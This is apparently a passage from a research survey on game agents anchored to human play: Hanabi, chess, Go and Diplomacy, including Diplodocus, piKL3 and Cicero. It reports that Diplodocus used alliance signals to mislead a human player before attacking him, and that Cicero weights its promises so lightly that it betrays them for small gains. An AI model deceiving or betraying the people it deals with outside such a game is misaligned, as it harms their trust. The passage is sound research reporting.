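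The researchers trained a clone of human play on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena and used it as the shared policy. Their version, piKL-SPARTA, chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because scores go up to 25 in Hanabi and 1 in Diplomacy.

| Agent | Accuracy on human moves | Score when both players search | Score when one searches and the other is the clone |
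|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, no penalty | 25.3% | 20.23 | 20.56 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 21.16 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 20.02 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 17.71 |
| piKL-SPARTA, λ = 10 | About the same as the clone | 15.23 | 11.04 |
| Clone, no search | 63.6% | 8.81 | 8.81 |

At λ = 10, the agent predicted people as well as the clone did and scored much higher. The researchers looked through the games and found that the agent followed the clone's signalling conventions but avoided many of the clone's mistakes, especially those that would have lost the team its last life and reduced its score to zero.

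Much of the clone's low score comes from drawing its moves at random, which occasionally produces a terrible one. A clone that always plays its most probable move scores 19.72, with no loss of accuracy by this measure. When piKL-SPARTA also plays this way and both players search, it scores 21.98 at λ = 10, so planning adds about 2 points instead of 6.

The penalty also makes SPARTA's main assumption, that a searching player's partner follows the clone, more realistic. Without a penalty, two searching players both depart from the clone, so each misreads the other's moves. With λ at 0.5 they stay closer to the clone, and their score rises from 20.23 to 23.11. When the partner is the clone, the assumption is correct and the penalty makes less difference. The last column is therefore an easy test, since a real person would not follow the clone exactly. The study included no games with people.

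### Human-like engines since piKL

Allie, a chess program that adds search to a model trained to imitate human players, has played thousands of people. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million Lichess games to predict a player's next move, how long they would take to play it, and the result of the game. Allie's tree search uses these predictions, and it searches longest in positions where it predicts a person would think longest.

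Search raised Allie's overall accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared at ratings of 2300 and above. It affected playing strength much more. Zhang and colleagues compared Allie's estimated rating with its opponents' ratings in 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

| Program | Average gap from opponents' rating | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the opponent's rating | 146 | 2138 |
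| Allie, no search | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie, same amount of search every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, search matched to human thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

The two versions that used search did the same amount of computation on average, so searching more in positions where people would think longer made the program a better match for its opponents. Some players praised Allie for making human mistakes, while others complained of late blunders and long pauses over obvious moves. All the players knew they were facing a program, so the study doesn't show whether they could have told it from a person.

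Better clones have since improved accuracy more than search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network that treats each square of the board as a separate input and also sees the last few positions. Without search, it matches 57.1% of human moves on the test set used for Allie. On the same positions, the original Maia matches 51.6% and its 2024 successor, Maia-2, matches 52.0%. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million. The comparison tests Maia-3 only without search, so it doesn't show whether planning would help a clone this accurate.

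*UniMaia* (2026), which uses written instructions to steer human-like chess play, reports both accuracy and the average probability its model gave to the move the person chose. This average gives a model credit for predicting that people are divided between two moves.

KataGo's developers released a clone of human Go play in July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, it can predict moves for players of different ranks and for professionals of different periods. Users can combine it with KataGo's usual self-play network so that KataGo plays in a more human style. The release notes, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the clone's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", and warn that it predicts the strongest amateurs less accurately because they read ahead. Search reduced the same weakness in Maia1900.

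Planning doesn't address every difference between a clone and a person. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda measured how well KataGo's clone matched human moves and how far each of its moves was from the previous one. They made its play more human-like by adjusting its move probabilities according to that distance.

*Matilda* (2026) uses a human policy to narrow down the moves, has an outside engine such as Stockfish evaluate them, and then reranks them with a small additional network. In Allie, the same human-trained network guides the search and evaluates the positions. Because Matilda keeps the engine separate, developers can change it without retraining the model of human play.

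## Diplodocus: the human anchor kept throughout training

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) extended piKL's penalty from play to training, applying it on every turn of every self-play game. Their no-press Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, came first in a tournament with people. The researchers also compared Diplodocus with agents that were held less closely to human play or not held to it. This comparison is the most direct test of whether an agent that starts from human play stays close to it during self-play training.

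### Many kinds of player

The original piKL gives every simulated player the same λ. The 2022 version, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), uses a list of λ values. In each iteration of planning, every simulated player draws a value from the list at random and uses it in the piKL formula. A high λ represents a player who keeps to human habits even when other moves are somewhat stronger, and a low λ represents one who nearly always picks the strongest move.

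Mixing the two kinds changes how often the agent expects serious mistakes. The table gives the probability that a simulated player picks the worse of two actions that people choose equally often. The last column uses a single λ, set to match the mixture on small mistakes.

| Cost of the worse action | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | Half at each | Single λ = 0.0537 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 0.005% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
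| 0.5 | 0.67% | Almost zero | 0.33% | 0.009% |

The mixture makes the large mistake about once in 300 turns, and the single λ about once in 11,000. Real players sometimes blunder badly, because they vary in skill and because the same person plays some positions better than others. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the mixture may predict this variety more reliably than a single λ, and they found that it gave better results in practice.

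piKL's convergence proof for two-player zero-sum games also covers these mixtures of λ values.

### An agent less human-like than the players it expects

As in the A/B game, an agent can plan for human mistakes without making them itself. Diplodocus plans as if every player, including itself, might have any λ on the list, then chooses its own move using the lowest λ. The simulated opponents respond to the agent's whole range of possible λs because real opponents don't know which kind of player the agent is. If the agent's own λ were zero and everyone else's were very high, it would play a best response to the clone.

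During games, Diplodocus plans with λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and plays at 0.0001. On the first turn, it uses higher values, from 0.01 to about 0.32, and plays at 0.01. This makes its openings more varied and closer to those people play.

### A fixed anchor in self-play

Diplodocus trains almost the same way as DORA, but its networks start out trained to imitate the play in about 46,000 human games, and DiL-piKL replaces regret matching as the planning method. Bakhtin and colleagues call the combination RL-DiL-piKL. They also dropped DORA's search for new actions, because the human anchor already provided enough variety.

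The anchor stays the same throughout training. However far the networks have moved, the penalty still measures the distance to the original human clone.

The proposal network learns to predict the moves of a player with a randomly drawn λ, so it still suggests ordinary human moves as well as stronger ones. The value network learns from games in which everyone plays somewhat like a person but makes fewer blunders than the clone. This matters for stalemate lines, defensive positions that hold only if the defender gives exactly the right orders. The clone sometimes gives a wrong order, so a network trained on its games would undervalue these positions.

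### Does a human start last?

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus, named after the lower of the two λ values they used in self-play. They compared them with four other agents trained by reinforcement learning, all with the same network design:

- **DORA** started from random play and used no human data.
- **DNVI** used nearly the same training method, but its networks started from human play. Nothing kept it there afterwards.
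- **DNVI-NPU** is a retrained version of HumanDNVI-NPU, the 2021 agent whose candidate actions all came from the human clone during training.
- **BRBot** learned an approximate best response to the clone, by training in games where the six other players copied it.

HedgeBot, which plans with human-trained networks and has no reinforcement learning, serves as a baseline.

Each test added one agent to a pool of eight others and ran 1,000 games, with all seven seats filled at random from the pool. Equally strong players would average a score of 14.3%. Each score in the table has a standard error of about one point.

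| Agent | Starting networks | Link to human play during self-play | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Random | None | 13% |
| HedgeBot | Human clone | No self-play | 14% |
| DNVI | Human clone | None | 15% |
| BRBot | Human clone | Other players copy the clone | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human clone | Clone proposes all actions | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Human clone | Penalty, with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% |
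| Diplodocus-Low | Human clone | Penalty, with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% |

Starting from human play made little difference when nothing in training kept the agent close to it. DNVI scored only two points more than DORA, a gap that could be due to chance. It scored only one point more than HedgeBot, so a long period of self-play added almost nothing to planning with human-trained networks. Freezing the proposals raised DNVI's score by five points, and the penalty raised it by 13 or 14.

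BRBot scored about ten points less than Diplodocus, although it trained entirely with human-like players. Bakhtin and colleagues say the likely reasons are that the clone plays some very bad moves that people would avoid, and that a best response can come to depend on the clone's quirks. Diplodocus trains with players whose planning removes many of those mistakes.

The test probably favoured Diplodocus somewhat. Five of the eight agents in the pool used DiL-piKL, so they resembled the players Diplodocus trained against. All eight relied on human data, which put DORA at a disadvantage. The agents also planned differently during the test games, so the scores don't depend on training alone.

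In another experiment by Bakhtin and colleagues, planning with DiL-piKL did little or no better than ordinary hedge when the networks were trained only on human games, but did much better when the networks came from RL-DiL-piKL training. The penalty therefore had most of its effect when the researchers used it in both training and play.

### Accuracy during training

Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked the agents during training, this time giving them all the same planning settings. They measured each agent's score against six HedgeBots, and how often its proposal network's most probable order matched the one a person gave in the held-out human games.

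DNVI and DORA moved away from human play as training continued, and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both score and accuracy. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its accuracy stayed high. DNVI began with the same human-trained networks as Diplodocus-High, so its loss of accuracy came from self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues had measured a similar decline in scores in 2021.

Diplodocus-High's accuracy comes partly from its network's training examples, half of which come from players with a λ of 0.1. At that level, piKL predicts people about as well as the clone does. The accuracy curve therefore describes the network's suggestions. The moves Diplodocus actually plays, with a λ of 0.0001, probably match human moves less often.

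The penalty also has to be strong enough to keep agents close to human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained Hanabi agents from a human clone with penalties of different weights. In every run, the KL divergence from the clone rose during the first few updates, probably because the agents were still learning to estimate values. It then fell in runs with a heavy penalty but kept rising in runs with a light one. Diplodocus-Low did well with a λ of only 0.0001 for half of its simulated players, but the other half had a λ of 0.1.

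### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net. One of the developers wrote in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that the games took place in January 2022. Each game had one agent and six people. All seven players were anonymous, and the people knew that one was an AI but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid people by the hour instead of for results.

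Players had five minutes per turn, and each game could end at random from game year 1909 onwards. Each agent played 50 games. The ranking below covers the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings that account for opponents' strength and the country each player had.

| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
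| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games and another scored 29% in a single game.

The error margins, each one standard error, are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. The evidence that Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot comes mainly from the games between agents. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is much clearer, at 14 points with a standard error of 5.

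An outside contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified, until the researchers noticed and corrected the error. The agents had trained for the intended distribution of end dates, and it is unclear whether the early endings helped or hurt them.

DORA's score is surprisingly good for an agent that had never seen human games. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the six people in DORA's games averaged 14.5% each, close to DORA's 13%. Unlike a Hanabi player, a Diplomacy player can gain ground through good tactics even when cooperation fails, so an agent can score near the average despite coordinating poorly.

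### What three experts thought

Because the players were anonymous, they could not learn an opponent's style over several games, which is normally an important part of Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore asked three expert players to review games from the tournament. Each expert studied 28 games, one per country for each agent, without knowing which agent was which.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
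|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like agent | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All nine answers named a version of Diplodocus, but the experts disagreed about which was better. Expert 2 called Diplodocus-Low very weak, while the other two rated it exceptional or very strong. Expert 1 thought Diplodocus-High cooperated little and was the agent they would least like to work with. Expert 2 praised its cooperation in one game but said it picked self-defeating fights in others. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

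The three experts agreed more about DORA. They all rated it poor overall and said it attacked too many neighbours at once and misjudged how people would react. Expert 1 noted that it did not account for players who wanted revenge, and would have loved to be in a game with it because winning would be easier.

BRBot had different problems. It sent many signals of cooperation, but Experts 2 and 3 found its support orders random or nonsensical. Expert 1 thought some signals were excellent but complained that BRBot offered to work with everyone, which "is equivalent to not indicating anything at all". Despite these signals, it attacked when it saw an opening. As with DORA, BRBot's score alone did not show how badly it coordinated. Experts 2 and 3 rated its cooperation poor, although its average score was only 3 or 4 points below Diplodocus's.

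### Strategies that people avoid

Even with its anchor, Diplodocus does not always play like a person. After the first turn, it uses a λ of 0.0001, at which an advantage of 0.07 percentage points of the final score cancels a human preference of 1,000 to 1.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, a later Diplomacy agent. Playing Germany, which usually relies on armies, Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. This left its border with France weakly defended, but most French players did not attack because they saw a Germany with fleets as no threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, even though it needed to hold centres there to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

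Diplodocus also used human signals to mislead people. In one game, it played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when they did not need it, which is a common way to propose an alliance. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The deception depended on a shared convention, because Zijlstra had to recognise the supports as an offer.

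Dharna and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours strategies with a high average reward, while people give more weight to the worst outcome. Zijlstra's account fits this explanation, although it is one player's recollection of selected games. When under attack, he now moves towards easily defended regions such as Scandinavia instead of holding his home centres, and says this helped him match Diplodocus's results for much of one tournament. He suspects the German opening would also raise his average score, but he still avoids it because it could ruin games he would otherwise do well in.

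## Hanabi: agents trained with a human anchor

Diplodocus could play in ways that people avoid without hurting its results, but a Hanabi agent that confuses its partner lowers the score they share. Researchers have used records of human Hanabi games to simulate an agent's partner and to keep the agent's own play close to human play.

### Training with a clone as the partner

The older method is to train a best response to a clone of human play, as Carroll and colleagues did in their simplified *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. For each kitchen layout, the researchers split their recorded human games in half and trained a clone on each half. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for a human partner.

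The agents started in self-play and gradually switched to the clone as their partner. In most layouts, agents paired with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well, because the clone earned points without them.

Training with the clone made the agents more flexible. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while their human partners filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and kept colliding with their partners until the humans gave way. The agents trained with the clone used both pots and tended to adapt to their partner's route.

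In the experiment with 60 people, the agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01). This result excludes 41 games in which the recording was faulty or the person made little effort to cooperate. With those games included, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues also could not rule out that the clone helped only because it was less predictable than a self-play partner, though they thought this unlikely.

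### How a best response exploits the clone

A clone learns from positions that people reached, so its behaviour in other positions can be arbitrary. Reinforcement learning tries many unusual moves and keeps any that happen to make the clone play better, even if they would confuse a person. Carroll and colleagues warned of this problem, which probably affected BRBot, the best-response agent in Diplomacy.

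Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, suspected that a best response to their clone of human Hanabi play on Board Game Arena had learned to exploit the clone's flaws. The clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself, the same as the clone in the piKL study. The best response scored 23.19 with the clone, which made them suspicious because their later agents scored about the same with much stronger partners. The score alone doesn't prove exploitation, because a skilled player can also compensate for a weak partner without exploiting its flaws.

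### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues designed a method called piKL3 that uses a human anchor to reduce these problems. It has three steps.

To improve the human model, the researchers had pairs of agents play 250,000 games using piKL search, with the clone as the anchor. Each agent drew its λ from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10, to represent players of different skill. A new network then learned to imitate these games, with the centre of the range as an extra input. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored 21.81 at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. The search and imitation can be repeated, always with the original clone as the anchor, but one round was enough in Hanabi.

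**Train an anchored best response.** The agent then trained with this improved model as its partner. It used Q-learning, which estimates Q(τ, a), the points the team will go on to score if the agent takes action a after seeing history τ. Each update moves the estimate towards

r + γ · Q(τ′, a′),

where r is the points just scored, τ′ is the history at the next step, and γ is a discount on later points. In ordinary Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest Q. In piKL3, it is the action with the highest

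Q(τ′, a) + λ · ln π(a | τ′),

where π is the original human clone. The agent chooses its own moves in the same way. The human term affects only the choice of action, so Q still estimates points in the game.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which makes the anchor a tie-breaker. If people choose one action ten times as often as another, the more common action gets an advantage of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. The agent therefore follows the human preference unless the other action seems better by more than that. If the other action seems a full point better, the agent takes it unless people choose the first more than about 22,000 times as often. Several hints may be worth almost the same to a partner who understands them, and in those cases the clone determines which convention the agent uses. The agent is also less likely to make an odd move for a small gain that comes from a quirk of the partner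 model.

piKL3 searches again during play because people sometimes create positions unlike any in training, where the network may choose a terrible move. Before each move, it simulates the rest of the game about 5,000 times, with the improved human model as its partner. The anchor for this search is the best-response agent, and λ is 2. At that setting, the piKL formula cuts the odds of a move that would lose 15 points by a factor of about 1,800, while a half-point difference changes the odds by only 28%. The search therefore mostly keeps the agent's choices but avoids disastrous moves.

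### Strangers and experts

Hu and colleagues first tested how well piKL3 plays with strangers. They recruited 56 people of all skill levels through board game forums, social media and Discord. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with the simple best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat, and random usernames and delays helped hide which partners were agents. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. The table gives average scores and standard errors, grouped by how participants rated their own skill.

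| Participants | With a human expert | With the simple best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts, but chance could explain piKL3's overall lead of 2.6 points, which has a standard error of about 2 if the averages are independent. The evidence is stronger for the 42 participants who were not experts. They averaged 11.7 points with a human expert, 16.5 with piKL3 and 16.7 with the simple best response. Experts did best with each other, probably because they knew the same published conventions. The agents had learned from a website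 with a broader mix of players.

The experiment showed no clear difference between the two agents, so Hu and colleagues ran another with experts only. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the agents, and knew which one they were playing with. They earned $0.60 per point.

| Agent | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple best response | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.5% ± 4.0 |
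| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

The p-values are 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games. Both are consistent with one-sided tests of whether piKL3 is better, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The results favour piKL3 but don't establish that it is the better partner. The researchers did not have the resources to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. The experiments do show that both agents trained on human data can play well with people.

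### A challenge with simulated people

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a 2025 benchmark, replaces people with human proxies hosted on the organisers' server. The organisers first cloned play from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a published system for giving and interpreting hints.

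The organisers then improved the clones through self-play, minimising

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(clone‖agent),

where L is the usual self-play loss and λ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The two-player clones had lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games with their copies, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%. After this training, every proxy did so in fewer than 0.5% of games. The two-player proxies scored 22.55 and 22.97 with their copies, 3 to 4 points more than the clones.

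To check that the proxies still played like people, the organisers measured how often the proxies predicted human moves. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% in two-player games and from 51% to 44% in three-player games. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and they played well with the original clones. In one game the organisers annotated by hand, 88% of a proxy's moves followed the conventions. The organisers did not test the proxies with live players.

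In the organisers' runs with a light penalty, the KL divergence from the clone kept rising and accuracy on human moves fell. All the agents in the table started from the same two-player clone.

| λ | Accuracy on human moves | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero-score games out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
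| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Training without a penalty halved accuracy from the clone's 67.4%. As with DNVI in Diplomacy, the agent drifted from human play despite starting from it. The agent with no penalty scored higher than the clone in self-play, but the two coordinated badly with each other. A moderate penalty also produced many more perfect games in self-play than no penalty. The human anchor therefore seems to have helped the agents learn, as it did in StarCraft, although the comparison used only one run per setting.

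### How far a thousand games go

The organisers give entrants only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games, to encourage methods that need little human data. They trained their own baselines on 1,000 games of each kind. The table shows average scores with the proxies.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
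| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None in Hanabi training | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | None in Hanabi training | 5.43 | 14.38 |
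| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full private dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |

How much an anchor helps depends on the quality of the clone. The two-player clone trained on 1,000 games predicted 46% of human moves and scored only 2.12 with the proxies. Anchoring self-play to it raised the score to 12.76, still well below what Off-Belief Learning achieved without human games. With the full dataset, a best response to the clone came close to the 22.76 that the proxies score with each other. This test was easier because the clone and the proxies were built from the same games and may share quirks.

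The best responses also show that an agent can play well with its partner without playing like it. In two-player games, the best response trained on 1,000 games predicted 25% of human moves, far fewer than the clone did, but outscored the clone by 17 points.

The challenge may test rare conventions only lightly. In its published two-player games, Fukushima and Puphal found that about 2% of plays immediately followed a hint about a different card, as in a finesse. Off-Belief agents at level 5 made such plays less than 0.5% of the time. The proxies may also have lost this convention, as Fukushima and Puphal's clone did.

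### Language models as players

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in the challenge. Its median score in two-player games was zero, even when it was given a description of the conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models from around the same time in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Teams in this study kept their points after losing all their lives, so these scores are not comparable with those in the challenge.

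Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. When four of the best models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew, instead of getting this information from the game software, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Adding one Grok-3-mini to a team of o4-minis gave a score in between, whereas scores collapse when self-play agents from separate runs play together. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share some expectations about what a hint means, but Ramesh and colleagues tested only this one pair of models.

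Newer models do much better, at least when they can write a program to play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write and test a Hanabi program without access to other partners. Some runs also included a written guide to the basic H-Group conventions. The researchers tested the programs with the challenge's two-player proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows those conventions.

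| Agent | With a copy | Cross-play | With the proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
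| Self-play anchored to GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents with a large entropy bonus scored only 11.64 with the proxies, so good cross-play again did not result in good play with human conventions. Off-Belief agents did well with the proxies and very badly with Will-Hanabi, although both partners are supposed to use H-Group conventions. The proxies may play better with an unfamiliar partner than a bot with fixed rules does, but the scores don't show which plays more like a person.

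The guide made a large difference with Will-Hanabi but not with the proxies, where the drop from 19.34 to 18.17 could be due to chance. Even without the guide, the models had more than the rules to work from. The four main models earned 83% to 89% of the available points when questioned about the conventions, so they had probably learned about them in training.

The best agents in the table combine self-play with an anchor, but the anchor is a program written by a language model instead of a clone. The training objective adds a penalty of

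−λ · ln π(a*),

where a* is the action that the program would take, π(a*) is the probability that the agent gives it, and λ is 0.2. This equals λ times the KL divergence from the program to the agent, because the program always picks a single action. Unlike a clone, this anchor needs no recorded human games.

A written guide can also preserve conventions that are too rare for a clone to learn well. For example, Chirra and colleagues report that the programs written with the guide carried out the finesse. They tested these programs only with other programs, and caution that the results are not evidence that they would coordinate safely or effectively with people in real-world settings.

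## Cicero: human-anchored planning with negotiation in English

The Diplomacy and Hanabi agents described so far communicated only through moves and hints. Cicero, which Meta introduced in November 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the private messages between players, so it had to follow human conventions in English as well as on the board. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which self-play agents did well at their tasks but developed language that people could not interpret. The researchers used reinforcement learning only for Cicero's strategy, and trained the part that writes messages entirely on human data. Their dataset had 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in total.

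### One turn of negotiation

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and is fighting England, although both would gain from a truce. Cicero has proposed one, and England replies.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A model trained to imitate human play takes the board, the recent moves and the messages, and assigns a probability to each set of orders. This model is the anchor policy, so the anchor changes with the conversation. For example, if England agrees to withdraw, a withdrawal becomes more probable.

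A clone used alone is easy to manipulate. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the clone assigns a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The clone now assigns Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, players rarely send such thanks unless there was an agreement, so the clone treats the message as evidence of one.

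Cicero corrects for this with piKL, which also considers what each player would gain. Cicero plans separately for each opponent, using an anchor based on the messages the two have exchanged, while another model supplies the orders of the other five players. Planning in pairs keeps Cicero from assuming that players know about conversations they weren't part of. If France and Germany have secretly agreed to attack England, Cicero shouldn't predict that England will prepare for it.

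Cicero then combines these predictions and chooses its own orders. It also chooses orders to propose to the player it is writing to. It picks the ones that help it most from those that are reasonably likely both under piKL and under a model of what people discuss. The two sets of orders together are called an intent. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message to fit the intent. For example, if Cicero intends to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support.

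Several filters then check the message. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and they rejected 53% of candidate messages in live games. Another filter looks for messages that contradict the intent. When the choice of message could substantially affect Cicero's score, a further filter compares eight candidates, estimates how the recipient would respond to each, and discards the worst three. This makes Cicero less likely to reveal an attack to its victim.

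Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest orders when the turn ends. In the truce example, if England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. If England refused, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept fighting. If England demanded that France also give up two exposed positions, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

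### What self-play changed

Reinforcement learning trained only a value network and a policy network, neither of which takes messages as input, and left Cicero's language model unchanged. The human anchor affects both training and play, but in different places.

| Part of Cicero | Source | Link to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Human messages | Imitation only |
| Order predictions that use messages | Human games | Serve as the anchor during play |
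| Value and policy networks | Self-play | Penalty for leaving a clone that ignores messages, λ = 0.03 |
| Forecasts of other players | Planning during play | Penalty, with λ from 0.001 to 0.3 before adjustments |
| Cicero's own orders | Planning during play | Penalty, λ = 0.003 |

Simulating conversations in self-play would have taken too much computation, but ignoring them completely would have lost the coordination they make possible. The researchers therefore used a clone that predicts the orders of all seven players together. If people often arrange joint attacks in private, this clone gives matching orders a high probability even though it gets no messages as input. A penalty for deviating from the joint prediction preserves these patterns during self-play.

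Brown and colleagues tested the resulting value network in games with six clones that coordinated their orders. An agent using it scored 55%, compared with 47% for one using values from Diplodocus's training method and 45% to 46% for agents using values learned only from human play. In a separate test among planning agents that acted independently, Diplodocus's method did better, scoring 26% compared with 22%. Which values worked best therefore depended on whether the other players coordinated.

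The small λ on Cicero's own orders gives promises little weight. If the conversation makes a promised order 100 times as probable as a betrayal, Cicero still chooses the betrayal when it expects that to raise its score by more than 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points. Most of the λ values in its forecasts are higher, so Cicero generally expects other players to stick more closely than it does to what their conversations suggest.

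### The online league

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Cicero's success lowered the human average, so the par score of 14.3% is a fairer baseline, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The top player in that group averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

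The players in these games did not know they were facing an AI. No player wrote anything during play to suggest they had noticed, although one mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and that people make similar ones.

Cicero's orders give a more direct measure of coordination. An average of 2.6 support moves per game between Cicero and another player matched a move actually played. The average would have been 2.1 with the orders Cicero would have given before each turn's messages, and Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have averaged 1.6 in the same positions. Talking helped Cicero coordinate with people, but human players coordinated more with each other, averaging 3.5.

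### Tests with parts removed

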